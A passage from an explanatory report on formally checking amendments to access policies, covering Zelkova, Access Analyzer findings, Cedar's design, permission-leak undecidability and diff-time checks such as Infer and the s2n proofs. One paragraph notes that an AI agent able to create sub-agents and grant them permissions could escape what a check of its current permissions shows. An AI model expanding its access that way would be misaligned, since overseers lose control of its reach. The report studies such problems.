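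When a check fails, customers learn which statement caused the failure, but not which request. In 2018, Backes and colleagues planned to show users the request that the solver had found. The response format in AWS's *CheckNoNewAccess* has fields for the result, a message and the statement at fault, but none for a request. The statement is probably enough for the change from X to Y, since the lecturer would see the word "anyone" in it. It is less helpful if somebody has deleted a deny statement, because the deletion caused the new access but the check can presumably report only an allow statement that is still there. The check also reports one statement at a time, so a customer with several faulty statements has to fix the first and run the check again.

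All three checks set ceilings on access, and none warns customers that they are about to remove access somebody needs. In principle, customers could use the first check to enforce a floor, a minimum set of access that must remain allowed, by swapping the check's inputs. They would submit the amended policy as the reference and the floor as the "new" policy, and the check would pass only if the amended policy allowed everything in the floor. But the check would cover only the amended policy, and another policy might still block the access. Amazon's internal tool avoids this problem by analysing the policies together.

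### Who supplies the limits

The old policy is the easiest limit to set, because it already exists. People who can't agree on a ceiling can still agree to review whatever an amendment adds. But this gives a lot of weight to the first version, including its mistakes. It also allows gradual drift. If reviewers approve a small addition every week, each may be reasonable by itself, but after a year the policy may allow things nobody would have accepted in one step. A fixed ceiling prevents this, but somebody has to write it and the others have to accept it.

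AWS has written the limit on public access itself. According to a post on the AWS Security Blog, Zelkova compares the customer's policy with one special policy and reports public access if the customer's policy is more permissive. If the customer restricts access by network address, Zelkova reports "not public". Customers don't have to write this limit because nearly all of them mean roughly the same thing by "public". They don't all agree on who should read their payroll records, so AWS cannot write that limit for them.

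Customers therefore have to write most of the specific limits themselves, which is hard. Backes, Berrueco and colleagues write in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies* that Zelkova users need to work out which criteria matter to them, write these as formal queries, and interpret the results. Some advanced customers managed this, but most people who edit policies are not experts in formal logic.

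### Listing who has access

Backes, Berrueco and colleagues responded by changing the question. Zelkova's original users asked "is this policy correct?", and had to define "correct" before they could get a yes or no. The new method answers "who has access?" with a list of findings, each describing a group of requests. People then decide whether they intended each finding. They no longer have to write a specification in advance, but they still have to know what they want when they read the findings.

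IAM Access Analyzer has used this method since it launched in December 2019. A customer archives the findings that describe intended access. If a finding describes unintended access, the customer edits the policy. The service then analyses the new version and marks the finding as resolved if the access is gone.

The difficulty is to keep the list short enough to read. The method, called stratified abstraction, groups requests by the values that the policy itself mentions. The paper's example is a policy that controls access by the network a request comes from and the organisation that makes it. With simpler names, its three statements are:

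- Allow requests from network A or network B.
- Allow requests from organisation 2.
- Deny requests from network B, unless they come from organisation 1.

The policy mentions two networks and two organisations. Any other network is treated in the same way as every other unmentioned network, and the same goes for organisations, so each field has only three values that matter. This gives nine cells, of which the policy allows five:

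| | Organisation 1 | Organisation 2 | Any other organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network A** | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| **Network B** | allowed | refused | refused |
| **Any other network** | refused | allowed | refused |

Five findings, one for each allowed cell, would describe the policy exactly. But the top row doesn't need three of them, because the organisation makes no difference to requests from network A. Stratified abstraction reduces the five to three:

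1. The request comes from network A.
2. The request comes from organisation 2.
3. The request comes from network B and organisation 1.

To find them, the algorithm starts with the broadest possible description, "any network, any organisation", and narrows it only where necessary. For each description, it uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that fits that description but none of the narrower ones. If so, the description becomes a finding. If not, the algorithm replaces it with the narrower ones, skipping any that an existing finding already covers.

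| Description | Requests left to check | Does the policy allow any? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| any network, any organisation | other networks, other organisations | no | make it narrower |
| network A, any organisation | network A, other organisations | yes | finding 1 |
| network B, any organisation | network B, other organisations | no | make it narrower |
| any network, organisation 1 | other networks, organisation 1 | no | make it narrower |
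| any network, organisation 2 | other networks, organisation 2 | yes | finding 2 |
| network B, organisation 1 | all of them | yes | finding 3 |

This takes six checks, while searching every cell would take nine. The difference is larger for policies with more fields, because each field multiplies the number of cells.

Backes, Berrueco and colleagues tested the algorithm on policies that customers were using. They picked 1,387 at random and kept the 165 that had at least ten possible findings. The algorithm took less than 430 milliseconds per finding on every policy but one, which took about 2.3 seconds. It produced at most a fifth of the possible findings for 64% of the policies, and at most half for 85%. A fifth of several hundred possible findings is still a lot to read, though, and the tests did not measure how well people judge what they read.

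### What people can still approve by mistake

The three findings describe the policy only approximately. They cover six cells, but the policy allows only five. The extra cell is organisation 2 on network B, which finding 2 includes and the deny statement blocks. An exact version would have to read "organisation 2, except from network B", but the algorithm avoids exceptions to keep each finding a simple positive statement.

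This error is safe because the findings may include some requests that the policy refuses, but they never leave out a request that it allows. Anyone who accepts every finding can therefore accept the whole policy.

But it can cause trouble when the policy changes. Suppose somebody amends the deny statement so that it no longer applies to organisation 2. Members of that organisation can now get in from network B. If the algorithm runs again, it produces the same three findings, because finding 2 already covered the cell that has just opened. Nobody gets a new finding to review, so a person who approved finding 2 knowing that the deny statement blocked organisation 2's access from network B would not learn that this had changed.

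Comparing the old and new formulas directly would catch this change, and the counterexample would be a request from organisation 2 on network B. So the list of findings cannot replace a comparison of versions. Customers of IAM Access Analyzer might miss this change even if they used both, because the tool's new-access check cannot compare conditions on organisation membership.

People may also approve an accurate finding that they misunderstand. For example, the finding may show "organisation 2" only as an identification number, and the reviewer may take it for a current partner when its contract ended last year. A correct approval can also go out of date even if nobody amends the policy. If organisation 2 admits new members, they get access too, but the policy's text stays the same, so Zelkova has no change to compare.

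Some access may never appear on the list. Customers setting up the service choose a zone of trust, which is either one account or their whole organisation. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* explains that the service treats sharing inside the zone as safe and produces no external finding for it. If a company chooses the whole organisation and one department opens its salary files to another, the company gets no external finding. AWS (2025) added separate findings for access from inside, but customers have to pay for these and specify which resources to monitor.

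Finally, a policy author can proceed despite a warning. A walkthrough on the AWS News Blog adds storage access to a policy, and the check reports new access. An author who intended this clicks "Next". Allowing this is reasonable, because many amendments are supposed to add access, and the solver has no information about which additions the author wants. But a lecturer who believes that "anyone" means "anyone on the course" could also click "Next".

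## Deciding what the policy language may express

Zelkova can check a policy against a limit only if the policy language can express both. A richer language would let people write more kinds of limits, but the formulas would be harder to solve, and some questions would have no reliable method for answering them. Before anyone writes a policy, the designers of the language have therefore decided much of what a solver can check.

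### What the AWS language leaves out

The AWS language has no loops, no arithmetic, no way to measure the length of a string, and no memory that changes while the engine handles a request. Each omission prevents customers from writing some sensible rules, but it also saves the solver work:

| Left out | A rule that customers can't write directly | What the solver avoids |
|---|---|---|
| Loops | Allow a request if a chain of managers, however long, links the requester to the file's owner | Considering every possible number of repetitions |
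| Arithmetic | Allow a refund if the price plus the postage is under $100 | Combining sums with string patterns, which some solvers can't do |
| String lengths | Refuse file names that are longer than the folder's name | Linking two unknown strings through a number |
| Changing state | Allow three downloads a day | Considering every possible sequence of requests |

Customers can get around some of these limits by having another program do the calculation. For instance, a program could count each user's downloads and supply the total with every request, so the policy only has to compare that total with three.

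With this workaround, the solver can no longer check the whole rule. *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* (2025) observes that languages such as Cedar leave any additional computation to the system that calls them. A solver can prove that the policy refuses every request with a total of three or more, but it can't prove that the calling system counts correctly.

Each condition in an AWS policy also tends to test only one part of a request. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies* (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024) describes a simplified version of the language in which every condition is limited in this way. In that version, a policy can require a particular user name and a particular range of addresses, but it cannot require the address to match one registered for that user.

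### Permissions that can change permissions

The omission of changing state matters most, because of a result much older than cloud computing. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Michael Harrison, Walter Ruzzo and Jeffrey Ullman studied systems in which users can change one another's rights. Their model is a table with a row for each user, a column for each user or file, and a set of rights in each cell. Users change the table by running commands, such as this one:

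```
share(a, b, f):
    if a has "own" on f
    then add "read" to b's rights on f
```

Commands can also remove rights, and create or delete users and files. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that didn't have it before. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no procedure can always determine whether a given right can leak. Their proof uses the table to imitate a computer. Users stand for memory cells, rights stand for their contents, and commands carry out the steps of a program. A certain right leaks only if the program finishes, and no procedure can always predict whether a program will finish.

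The question becomes decidable under tight restrictions. If each command makes only one change, the shortest route to a leak never removes anything and needs at most one new user, so a search can stop after a calculable number of steps. If commands can't create anything, the table has finitely many possible states, although the question is still PSPACE-complete. These restrictions exclude ordinary features. For example, a command limited to one change can't both create a file and make its creator the owner.

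The 1976 result does not apply to a question about one fixed policy, because nothing changes during the search. The solver looks for a single request with a fixed number of parts, whereas a leak in the 1976 model may need a sequence of commands of any length. After an amendment, Zelkova can answer the same kind of question about the new version. AWS avoids an undecidable question about all future policies by checking each policy as it appears.

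A proof about a policy may no longer hold once someone edits the policy. Suppose the cs240 policy bars teaching assistants from reading the class roster but lets them edit the policy itself. Zelkova could correctly prove that assistants can't read the roster, and an assistant could then edit the policy to gain access. The university could prevent this with a ceiling that forbids assistants to edit policies, or by checking every edit before it takes effect. An AI agent that can create other agents and give them permissions raises the same problem, since a check of its current permissions doesn't show what those agents might eventually be able to do.

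### Cedar, a language restricted on purpose

AWS customers were already writing access policies when Zelkova was built, so its developers had to handle the language as it was. Developers use Cedar, another policy language, to control access inside their own applications. Its designers could choose the language's features with solvers in mind. As in AWS policies, the default is to refuse access, and a "forbid" overrides a "permit".

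Cedar can also express relations between the parts of a request. This policy lets people read a file if they belong to the assistants' group of the course it comes from:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal in resource.course.assistants };
```

One policy covers every course, and the university can change who the assistants are without amending it.

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that they wanted a language that was expressive, fast, safe and easy to analyse, and that the first goal conflicts with the other three. They left out several common features:

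| Refused feature | Reason |
|---|---|
| General loops | Every decision must finish, and quickly |
| Side effects, such as changing stored data | The order in which the engine evaluates policies must not matter |
| Null, a special value for missing data | It is a notorious source of programming errors |
| Width subtyping, which lets a record with extra fields stand in for one with fewer | It would make the translation for the solver too difficult |

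Cedar policies can add and subtract whole numbers and multiply them by constants. The translation represents each number with 64 bits, so the solver has a finite range of values to consider.

The designers also kept quantifiers, such as "for every group", out of the formulas they give to the solver. This causes difficulty when groups contain other groups. Suppose a policy applies only if the group "assistants" is inside the group "staff" and "staff" is inside "assistants". This can never happen, because Cedar doesn't allow circular membership. But a solver that lacks this rule can return a counterexample with a circular hierarchy.

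A general rule that no group is inside itself, together with one that membership carries over from group to group, would prevent this. Cutler and colleagues found that the quantifiers in such rules make the problem undecidable, so the solver may time out or return "unknown". Their solution relies on the fact that any policy refers to a finite number of groups and other entities. The translation states the rules only for those. In this example, it needs:

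```
¬(assistants in assistants)
(assistants in staff) ∧ (staff in assistants) ⇒ (assistants in assistants)
```

These two lines rule out the circular hierarchy, and they contain no quantifiers.

Cutler and colleagues state that the resulting translation is sound, complete and decidable, and that no earlier language for access rules had a translation with all three properties. Completeness means that whenever the check reports a violation, some request can cause it. By 2024 they had proved soundness and completeness on paper and were still working on proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. According to AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, both properties now have Lean proofs.

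Completeness is valuable when people amend rules often, because reviewers who see many false alarms may start to ignore them. But completeness depends on the schema, which describes the kinds of data an application uses. The solver checks all data that fits the schema, including combinations the application would never produce. A counterexample might involve a file whose owner has no link to its course, even if the university's software always prevents that.

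### How fast Cedar is

Cutler and colleagues compared Cedar with OpenFGA, a language for rules about relationships, and Rego, a more general language that draws on the logic language Datalog. They wrote the rules for three applications in each language and timed decisions on random requests. Cedar's median times were shorter by these factors:

| Application | Compared with OpenFGA | Compared with Rego |
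|---|---|---|
| Document sharing | 28.7 | 60.4 |
| Code hosting | 34.4 | 80.8 |
| To-do lists | 35.2 | 42.8 |

In the document-sharing application, Cedar's median time rose from 4 to 5 microseconds and Rego's from 76 to 676 as the number of users, groups, documents and folders grew from 5 of each to 50.

Part of this advantage comes from work done in advance. Torlak (2024) explains in *Cedar*, a set of slides on the language, that Cedar receives a list of all the groups above each entity, so it can look up membership in one step. The Rego policies had to trace membership during each request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better if the application traces membership beforehand, but this moves some of the access logic out of the policy. They also report that OpenFGA's developers hadn't optimised the in-memory storage used in the test.

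These are times for deciding single requests. To time checks that cover all requests, the researchers rewrote each application's policies and had a solver compare the old and new versions. Translating and solving took 75.1 milliseconds on average. The researchers have no matching figure for Rego, and argue that a tool to analyse it would be hard to build because the equivalence of two Datalog programs is undecidable. A policy language can therefore guarantee that every decision finishes and still be too expressive for a solver to reliably compare every pair of policies.

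### Tools for checking Cedar policies

AWS has since released the translator as open-source software, along with a command-line tool that compares two sets of policies. For each kind of action, the tool reports one of the same four outcomes as Zelkova's comparisons. It can also find problems within one set, such as a permit that has no effect because a forbid blocks everything it allows.

AWS demonstrates the tool on a photo-sharing application. The original policy lets people view photos they own, as well as any PNG or JPEG image that isn't private. A developer splits it into three simpler policies:

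- Permit owners to view their photos.
- Permit anyone to view PNG and JPEG images.
- Forbid anyone to view private photos.

The tool reports that the new set is less permissive. The forbid overrides the first permit, so owners can no longer see their own private photos. If the developer removes the forbid and adds "unless the photo is private" to the second permit, the tool proves that the new set is equivalent to the original.

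### What the restrictions cost

Cedar could express nearly everything in the two applications that Cutler and colleagues took from OpenFGA. Their one simplification was to require each code repository to have a single organisation as its owner, whereas OpenFGA allows several owners, which may be people or organisations. They also translated a set of sample AWS policies into Cedar by hand and found this fairly direct.

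Tighter restrictions exclude many more policies. *Brain API* (2026) describes a control system for AI agents whose rules can compare a field only with a constant. Its developers could express less than a quarter of Cedar's published example policies in this form, because so many depend on relations such as ownership. In 81 test requests, the system never granted one that Cedar refused, but it refused three of the ten that Cedar granted.

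A narrower language can make enforcement easier to verify. *Access Control as Verified Parse Constraints* (2026) gives up some of Cedar's expressiveness to generate enforcement code that provably matches each rule. Cedar's developers instead test their engine against a formal model with many random inputs. At the other extreme, *Policy as Code, Policy as Type* proposes writing policies in Agda, a full programming language in which every program finishes. Policy writers could then use large libraries of mathematics, but they would generally have to write proofs themselves, which would be hard for every small amendment.

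The designers of a language can also amend it later, but doing so takes work. The Cedar project, for example, accepted a new operator that tests an entity's type. It was proposed in June 2023 and released that December, and developers had to update the formal model, its proofs and the testing system to include it.

Changing the meaning of existing text is riskier. The project considered banning stray spaces inside names throughout the language, but chose a narrower change because some customers might already have forbid policies that contain such spaces. Under the ban, those policies would cause errors. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that the engine ignores a policy that causes an error, so the ban could have allowed access that a customer had forbidden, even if no one had edited a policy.

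### Counting addresses to define "public"

Some questions about policies are hard to answer even when the policy language is restricted. In 2024, AWS had to develop new techniques because it had changed its definition of public access.

Under the earlier definition, a policy that restricted access by network address was not public, even if it listed hundreds of large address ranges that together covered the whole internet. After talking to customers, AWS decided to treat access from more than 16,777,216 addresses, the size of one /8 range, as public. The exact number is a convention, and a policy that admits 16 million addresses still does not count as public.

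SMT solvers generally can't count how many addresses would work. D’Antoni and colleagues avoid counting addresses one by one by grouping those that the policy treats alike. In their example, Alice may connect from 14.0.0.0/7 and Bob from 20.0.0.0/7, but a deny statement blocks 14.0.0.0/8. This gives three groups:

| Group | Number of addresses | Can anyone get in? |
|---|---|---|
| 14.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | no |
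| 15.0.0.0/8 | 16,777,216 | yes, Alice |
| 20.0.0.0/7 | 33,554,432 | yes, Bob |

One address can represent its whole group, so the solver only has to determine whether the policy allows any request from that address. It then adds up the sizes of the groups that get in:

```
  (if allowed(14.0.0.0) then 16777216 else 0)
+ (if allowed(15.0.0.0) then 16777216 else 0)
+ (if allowed(20.0.0.0) then 33554432 else 0)  >  16777216
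```

The total is 50,331,648, so the policy is public.

This formula needs addition, which the solver NFA2SAT can't combine with strings. The researchers therefore wrote a second version, in which a separate program first works out which combinations of groups would exceed the limit. Here, the third group is enough by itself, and so are the first two together:

```
allowed(20.0.0.0) ∨ (allowed(14.0.0.0) ∧ allowed(15.0.0.0))
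```

In a test on 700,000 policies with a three-second limit, the version with addition ran out of time on 13 policies and the other on 7. Both averaged 8 milliseconds. In the worst case, the number of groups grows exponentially with the size of the policy, but the tested policies had at most nine groups.

Most of the effort went into the research needed to find a suitable formula. The method also requires each condition to concern only one part of a request. Cedar policies can break this restriction by testing whether an address falls within a range stored for the particular user. Two addresses might then be equivalent for Alice but not for Bob, and the ranges written in the policy would no longer be enough to form the groups.

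### Permissions that pass between accounts

Delegation causes a different difficulty, because the solver needs to consider several policies together. Barnett and colleagues illustrate this with three versions of the request in which the role Ace, in account 111, wants to read a file in account 222:

- **Case A:** The file's policy grants access to account 111, but Ace has no policy.
- **Case B:** Ace's policy allows the request, but the file has no policy.
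- **Case C:** Ace's policy allows the request, and the file's policy grants access to account 111.

AWS grants the request only in case C. Suppose somebody used Zelkova to test each policy separately, with Ace as the requester:

| Case | Does Ace's policy allow it? | Does the file's policy allow it for Ace? | AWS's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | refused |
| B | yes | no | refused |
| C | yes | no | granted |

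Cases B and C have the same pair of answers but different decisions, so no method of combining the two answers can be right in both cases. The two answers omit the fact that in case C the file's policy allows the request for account 111.

Testing the file's policy twice, as described earlier, supplies that fact. To do this in general, Barnett and colleagues had to create a small language that describes how the engine passes permissions along, with separate rules for different types of identity. They then had to test that their model matched the engine.

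The resulting tool has a median time of 182 milliseconds and a 99th percentile of 349, which is slower than Zelkova was on single policies in 2018. On 3,819 requests from an Amazon security team, it gave the same answers as the team's earlier tool but took 99.94 milliseconds longer on average, which the paper gives as a 1.31-times slowdown. The earlier tool combined policies with custom code written for that team. The team still switched to the new tool because the new model had been tested against the engine and could handle more types of policy.

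### Information that passes between devices

Even a complete analysis of who may do what can miss the combined effect of several permitted actions. *Checking Information Flow in Cloud-based IoT Access Control Policies (Extended Version)* (Ceragioli, Galletta and Lunati, 2026) studies networks of connected devices, such as locks, sensors and light bulbs. The devices publish messages on named topics, and AWS policies control which topics each device may publish to or receive messages from.

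In one example, set in a smart building, information about a lock on the first floor should stay within that floor's access system. The lock is meant to send messages to a presence sensor, which is meant to send messages to a light bulb on the same floor. But the policy for light bulbs lets each bulb set its own name and subscribe to a topic that ends in that name. A compromised bulb on the second floor can set its name to "#", which the messaging system treats as a wildcard, and receive messages meant for other bulbs. Information from the lock can then reach the second floor through the sensor.

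To find such routes, the researchers' tool first uses a solver to determine, for each pair of devices, whether one could send a message that the other could receive. It records the results as a graph, and then searches for a path from one device to another. The search is almost instant, but building the graph is hard. With a straightforward translation, a solver could need hours for a single pair. The tool therefore works in three stages:

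1. Ignore the requirement that the subscription match the topic. If the remaining conditions still have no solution, the devices can't communicate.
2. Otherwise, check whether the receiver can subscribe to exactly the topic that the sender uses. If so, they can communicate.
3. If neither test settles the matter, try topics with one level, then two, and so on up to eight, the most that AWS allows.

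In a test with 258 real device policies, the first two stages settled 97.5% of cases, and the tool built the whole graph in less than 64 seconds. That is fast enough for an occasional audit but much slower than most single-policy checks, which take a fraction of a second. The third stage also depends on the limit of eight levels, so the messaging system's restrictions help keep the problem manageable.

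Ceragioli and colleagues assume that an attacker can make a device do anything its policies allow. Their guarantees therefore still hold when somebody replaces a device or an attacker takes it over, but the tool may also report routes that the devices would never use in normal operation.

The researchers leave the analysis of how an amendment affects information flow to future work. A change to one device's policy can affect only the pairs that include that device. In a network of 258 devices, that is 515 of the 66,564 ordered pairs, so a tool could in principle recheck only those pairs after each change.

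## Running the check when the change is proposed

Whether it is worth rechecking only the parts that a change affects depends on how long a full check takes. A check at diff time, when a proposed change is under review, is useful only if it finishes while people are still waiting for it. Zelkova finishes fast enough for access policies. Two other projects do so for program code: Infer, which looks for errors in the apps of Facebook (now Meta), and a set of proofs about s2n, Amazon's encryption software.

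| | Zelkova | Infer | s2n proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people change | access policies | app code | encryption code |
| What the computer redoes | the whole check | the analysis of the changed code and whatever depends on it | the automated part of the proof |
| Time | under 160 milliseconds for 99% of questions (2018) | 15 to 20 minutes on average (target) | about 10 minutes for one algorithm |
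| What a pass means | no request breaks the limit | Infer found no new problems | the code matches its specification for the sizes checked |

O'Hearn (2018), in *Continuous Reasoning*, uses the title phrase for the general idea that formal reasoning about changing code should follow the same cycle of small, frequent changes as the code's development. Earlier supporters of formal verification sometimes wanted programmers to write a full specification before any code, as Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues recall in *Moving Fast with Software Verification*. By that standard, Facebook's constant changes looked like the worst possible case.

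### Zelkova solves each question afresh

When somebody amends a policy, Zelkova translates the new text and solves the question again from the beginning. It cannot simply reuse old results for unchanged statements, because deleting a deny statement, for example, can change what an untouched allow statement lets through. Rechecking the whole policy each time is practical because policies are short.

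Amazon's tool for analysing several policies together saves some work. Barnett and colleagues report that it stores each policy's formula and reuses it for later questions. The solvers still have to run for each new question about the combined policies.

Something also has to start the check. AWS has several triggers, and only some of them act before the new policy is in force:

| What starts the check | Example | Is the new policy already in force? |
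|---|---|---|
| Somebody asks for a check on a draft | Amazon's tool for organisation-wide caps | no |
| A customer tries to attach a policy to stored data | Amazon S3's Block Public Access | no |
| AWS detects that a policy has changed | IAM Access Analyzer | usually |
| A regular scan is due | IAM Access Analyzer | yes |

The Block Public Access setting keeps the public out of a customer's stored data. When the customer attaches or edits a policy, S3 calls Zelkova to check whether the policy would allow public access. The call is synchronous, so the customer's request cannot finish until Zelkova returns a result or the call times out.

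Because customers are waiting, AWS tries to avoid using the solver. *Block Public Access* (Bouchet, Cook and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that first reduces a policy to the part that concerns untrusted users. For example, the method can ignore a statement that applies only to the university's own account, because that statement can't let the public in. What remains is usually simple enough for the tool to verify from the text alone. This gives some support to Kaushik's doubts about solvers, but the shortcut follows from the formal definition of public access, and AWS still uses the solver for policies that the shortcut can't settle.

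IAM Access Analyzer reacts more slowly. AWS says it analyses a new or changed policy within about 30 minutes. The change itself takes effect sooner, after a delay that AWS describes as several seconds or longer. A mistake could therefore expose data for nearly half an hour before the customer receives a finding. This is still much better than an annual audit, but the check runs after the change is made rather than when it is proposed.

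Access Analyzer runs regular scans because change notices sometimes go missing. If it doesn't receive one, it picks up the change in its next scan, within 24 hours. Some changes never trigger an immediate check. For instance, if a company loosens a resource control policy, which is an organisation-wide cap on access to resources, outsiders may gain access to a file whose own policy nobody has edited. AWS states that a change to one of these caps doesn't prompt a new analysis of the affected resources, so their findings can be up to a day out of date. Triggers for any set of rules need to cover amendments to shared rules, because these can change the effect of many other rules without anyone editing them.

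### Infer reuses earlier results

Infer examines source code without running it. At first, it looked mainly for code that tries to use an object that doesn't exist and code that fails to release something it has finished with, such as a file. Nobody had to write a specification, because every programmer wants to avoid these errors. AWS could define "public access" on its customers' behalf for a similar reason.

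A full analysis of Facebook's mobile apps could take over four hours, but Calcagno and colleagues needed Infer to handle thousands of proposed changes a day and to comment on each within ten minutes on average. Facebook later gave a target of 15 to 20 minutes, including the time to fetch and build the code.

To meet such targets, Infer summarises each procedure, which is a named piece of code that other code can call. A summary has this form:

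```
{P} C {Q}
```

It means that if P is true when the procedure C starts, C won't cause any of the errors on Infer's list, and if C finishes, Q will be true afterwards. Infer works out P and Q by itself.

When one procedure calls another, Infer compares what the caller has with what the called procedure needs. It does this by solving the following problem, where ∗ joins descriptions of separate parts of memory and ⊢ means that the left side guarantees the right:

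```
H ∗ A ⊢ H′ ∗ F
```

H is what the caller has and H′ is what the called procedure needs. Infer has to find A, which is whatever is missing, and F, which is whatever is left over. Suppose a procedure has files x and z open and calls another procedure that needs x and y:

```
open(x) ∗ open(z) ∗ A  ⊢  open(x) ∗ open(y) ∗ F

A = open(y)
F = open(z)
```

Infer adds A to the caller's requirements, so anything that uses the caller must ensure that y is open. F records that the call does not change z. Infer builds the summaries this way, starting with procedures that call nothing else.

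For example, Infer found an error in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One line of code called a procedure to get a time, and a line just below it used the result. In some circumstances the procedure returned nothing, which would crash the program. A person reading those two lines would have had little chance of noticing the error, because its cause lay several calls deeper and Infer's full explanation had 61 steps. Infer's summary of the procedure already listed "nothing" as a possible result. The developers of OpenSSL fixed this error and 14 others that Infer had found.

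Every night, Infer analysed the latest version of the apps and stored the summaries. When a programmer submitted a change, Infer had to analyse only the procedures that the change modified and those that depended on them, and could use the stored summaries for the rest.

Infer also normally reports only problems that the change introduces. It identifies old problems by a label computed from the error's type and other details that don't depend on its location, so adding a few lines above an old error doesn't make it count as new. Like Zelkova's check for new access, this avoids warning people about problems they didn't cause, but it leaves old mistakes in place.

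### Why nightly reports failed

Facebook first ran Infer once a night on the whole Android app to produce a list of problems. The Infer team went through the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 problems to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The team thought that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms, but the developers fixed almost none of them.

The team then switched to diff time, showing Infer's comments next to the code during code review, and developers fixed over 70% of the reported problems. In the slides for his keynote *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*, O'Hearn dates this lesson to 2014 and stresses that the analysis was the same before and after the switch.

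Facebook's developers offered two explanations:

- **Mental effort:** A developer who receives a report about old code has to put aside their current work and remember how the old code works. During a review, they are already thinking about the code in question.
- **Relevance:** It is hard to find the right person to fix an old problem. Whoever caused it may have changed teams or left the company. A problem in a new change probably concerns the person who is submitting it.

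This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly trial involved only a few dozen reports, and they concerned different problems from the ones in new changes. Developers may reasonably have thought an error could wait if it had been in the app for months without obvious harm. Code under review is also easier to change, and a colleague is about to read it. It is impossible to tell from the figures how much of the difference comes from these influences and how much from the two explanations. But moving a check to diff time brings all these advantages, so the comparison is still a strong reason to do it.

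The explanations probably also apply to people who amend rules. A lecturer who has just written "anyone" in a policy knows what they meant and can respond to a warning immediately. If a security team finds the same word in a nightly list, it first has to track down the lecturer. The difference would be greater for rules that several parties have negotiated, because a year later the people who drafted a clause may have moved on, and correcting it would mean reopening the agreement.

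When the standard itself changes, everything already in place has to be checked against it, not just each new change. Facebook does this with Zoncolan, a tool that looks for security flaws in the more than 100 million lines of code behind its website. When engineers set Zoncolan to detect a new kind of flaw, it searches the existing code for every case in less than 30 minutes. For some kinds of flaw, it also checks each later change. In one six-month period, the checks on changes caught 211 severe problems and the full searches caught 122. Similarly, a university that adopts a new ceiling has to check all its existing policies against it, including those nobody plans to amend.

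### Useful reports instead of guarantees

Infer's record is weaker evidence about proof. Calcagno and colleagues write that its summaries are sound only for a simplified model of how programs run, which leaves out, among other things, programs that do several things at once. They warn that this kind of soundness does not guarantee that Infer catches every bug.

Infer's developers later added RacerD, a checker for data races, with even more modest aims. A data race occurs when two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time and at least one of them changes it. The developers had been working on a tool to prove that code had no races. But in 2016, the engineers responsible for Facebook's Android news feed were about to split its work into parts that run at the same time. They needed help well before the proof tool would be ready, so the developers dropped that goal and instead proved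 that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races.

Facebook's programmers made over 2,500 fixes in response to RacerD in the year to March 2018. They fixed about half of what this kind of analysis reported. They knew of only three Android races that RacerD missed that year, all because of bugs in the tool's own code.

RacerD's guarantee runs in the opposite direction from Zelkova's:

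| | If the tool reports a problem | If the tool reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Zelkova | the problem may be a false alarm | no request breaks the limit |
| Idealised RacerD | the problem is real | the code may still contain races |

A programmer with limited time will often prefer RacerD's guarantee, because every report is worth reading. Parties who want to know that an amended rule still excludes something dangerous need Zelkova's guarantee. Infer is therefore good evidence that people will act on automatic feedback about thousands of changes a day, but it does not show that anyone can prove important properties again at that rate.

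### Proofs that rerun after every change

The s2n project comes closer to this. It is Amazon's open-source implementation of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Galois, a formal verification company, helped prove that important parts of the code match their specifications, and the proofs run again on every proposed change.

One proof concerns HMAC, an algorithm that adds a tag to a message so that the recipient can detect tampering. It has several layers, and the upper ones hardly ever change:

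| Layer | How often it changes | Kind of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Security property: nobody without the key can distinguish the tags from random data | almost never | by hand |
| Published standard for HMAC | once between 2002 and 2018 | by hand |
| Detailed specification for messages that arrive in pieces | more often | partly by hand, partly automatic |
| Program code | most often | automatic |

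After a change to the code, the computer normally has to redo only the automatic proof that the code matches the detailed specification. For HMAC, this took ten minutes on average, well within the project's limit of one hour. The engineers also tested the proofs by inserting realistic mistakes into the code and confirming that the proofs failed.

The proofs started running in November 2016. By the time the team described them in 2018, they had run 956 times, and people had to repair them three times. Each repair was ready before reviewers finished reviewing the change that required it.

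These numbers overstate how well the proofs coped with change, because many of the 956 runs followed changes to other parts of s2n. In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Dodds, Launchbury and Magill say that cryptographic code suits formal proof partly because it rarely changes. Three repairs in 956 runs therefore does not mean that only one relevant change in 300 broke a proof.

To save time, the HMAC check also stops short of a full proof. It covers six algorithm versions, three key lengths and six message lengths, or 108 combinations. For each combination, it covers every possible key and message of those lengths. But messages can be up to about 16,000 bytes long, so most message lengths go unchecked.

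Later experience suggests that the approach can last. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (Dodds, 2022) reports that the proofs in one deployment had been running for over four years and covered hundreds of code changes. Keeping them running took deliberate work. Development teams generally allow less than an hour for automatic checks, and often less than 20 minutes, but a large proof can take several hours, so Galois often has to split it into parts that run at the same time.

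A failed proof also blocks the release of new software. Dodds expects that a team will probably switch off a proof that blocks releases without good reason. Galois therefore designs its proofs to survive small changes. For example, programmers can usually add a field for logging without affecting the s2n proofs. But some small changes to the code require very different reasoning, particularly in mathematical functions. The solver may also fail on a formula that differs only slightly from one it could solve before. Dodds and colleagues point out that the engineers who change the code usually don't have the skills to repair a proof.

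Access policies avoid most of this trouble because the solver finds a new proof each time, so people only have to maintain the limit and the translation. If an AI safety specification required proofs that experts had partly written by hand, changing it would be more like changing s2n.

The s2n proofs show that frequent changes to the code are manageable, but they provide little evidence about frequent changes to the specification in the upper layers. The HMAC standard changed once in about 16 years, and that revision did not alter how the algorithm behaves. A change that did would have forced experts to revisit the handwritten proofs. Galois needed about three months for the HMAC work and eight for the part of TLS in which two computers set up a connection.

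### Changes written by AI

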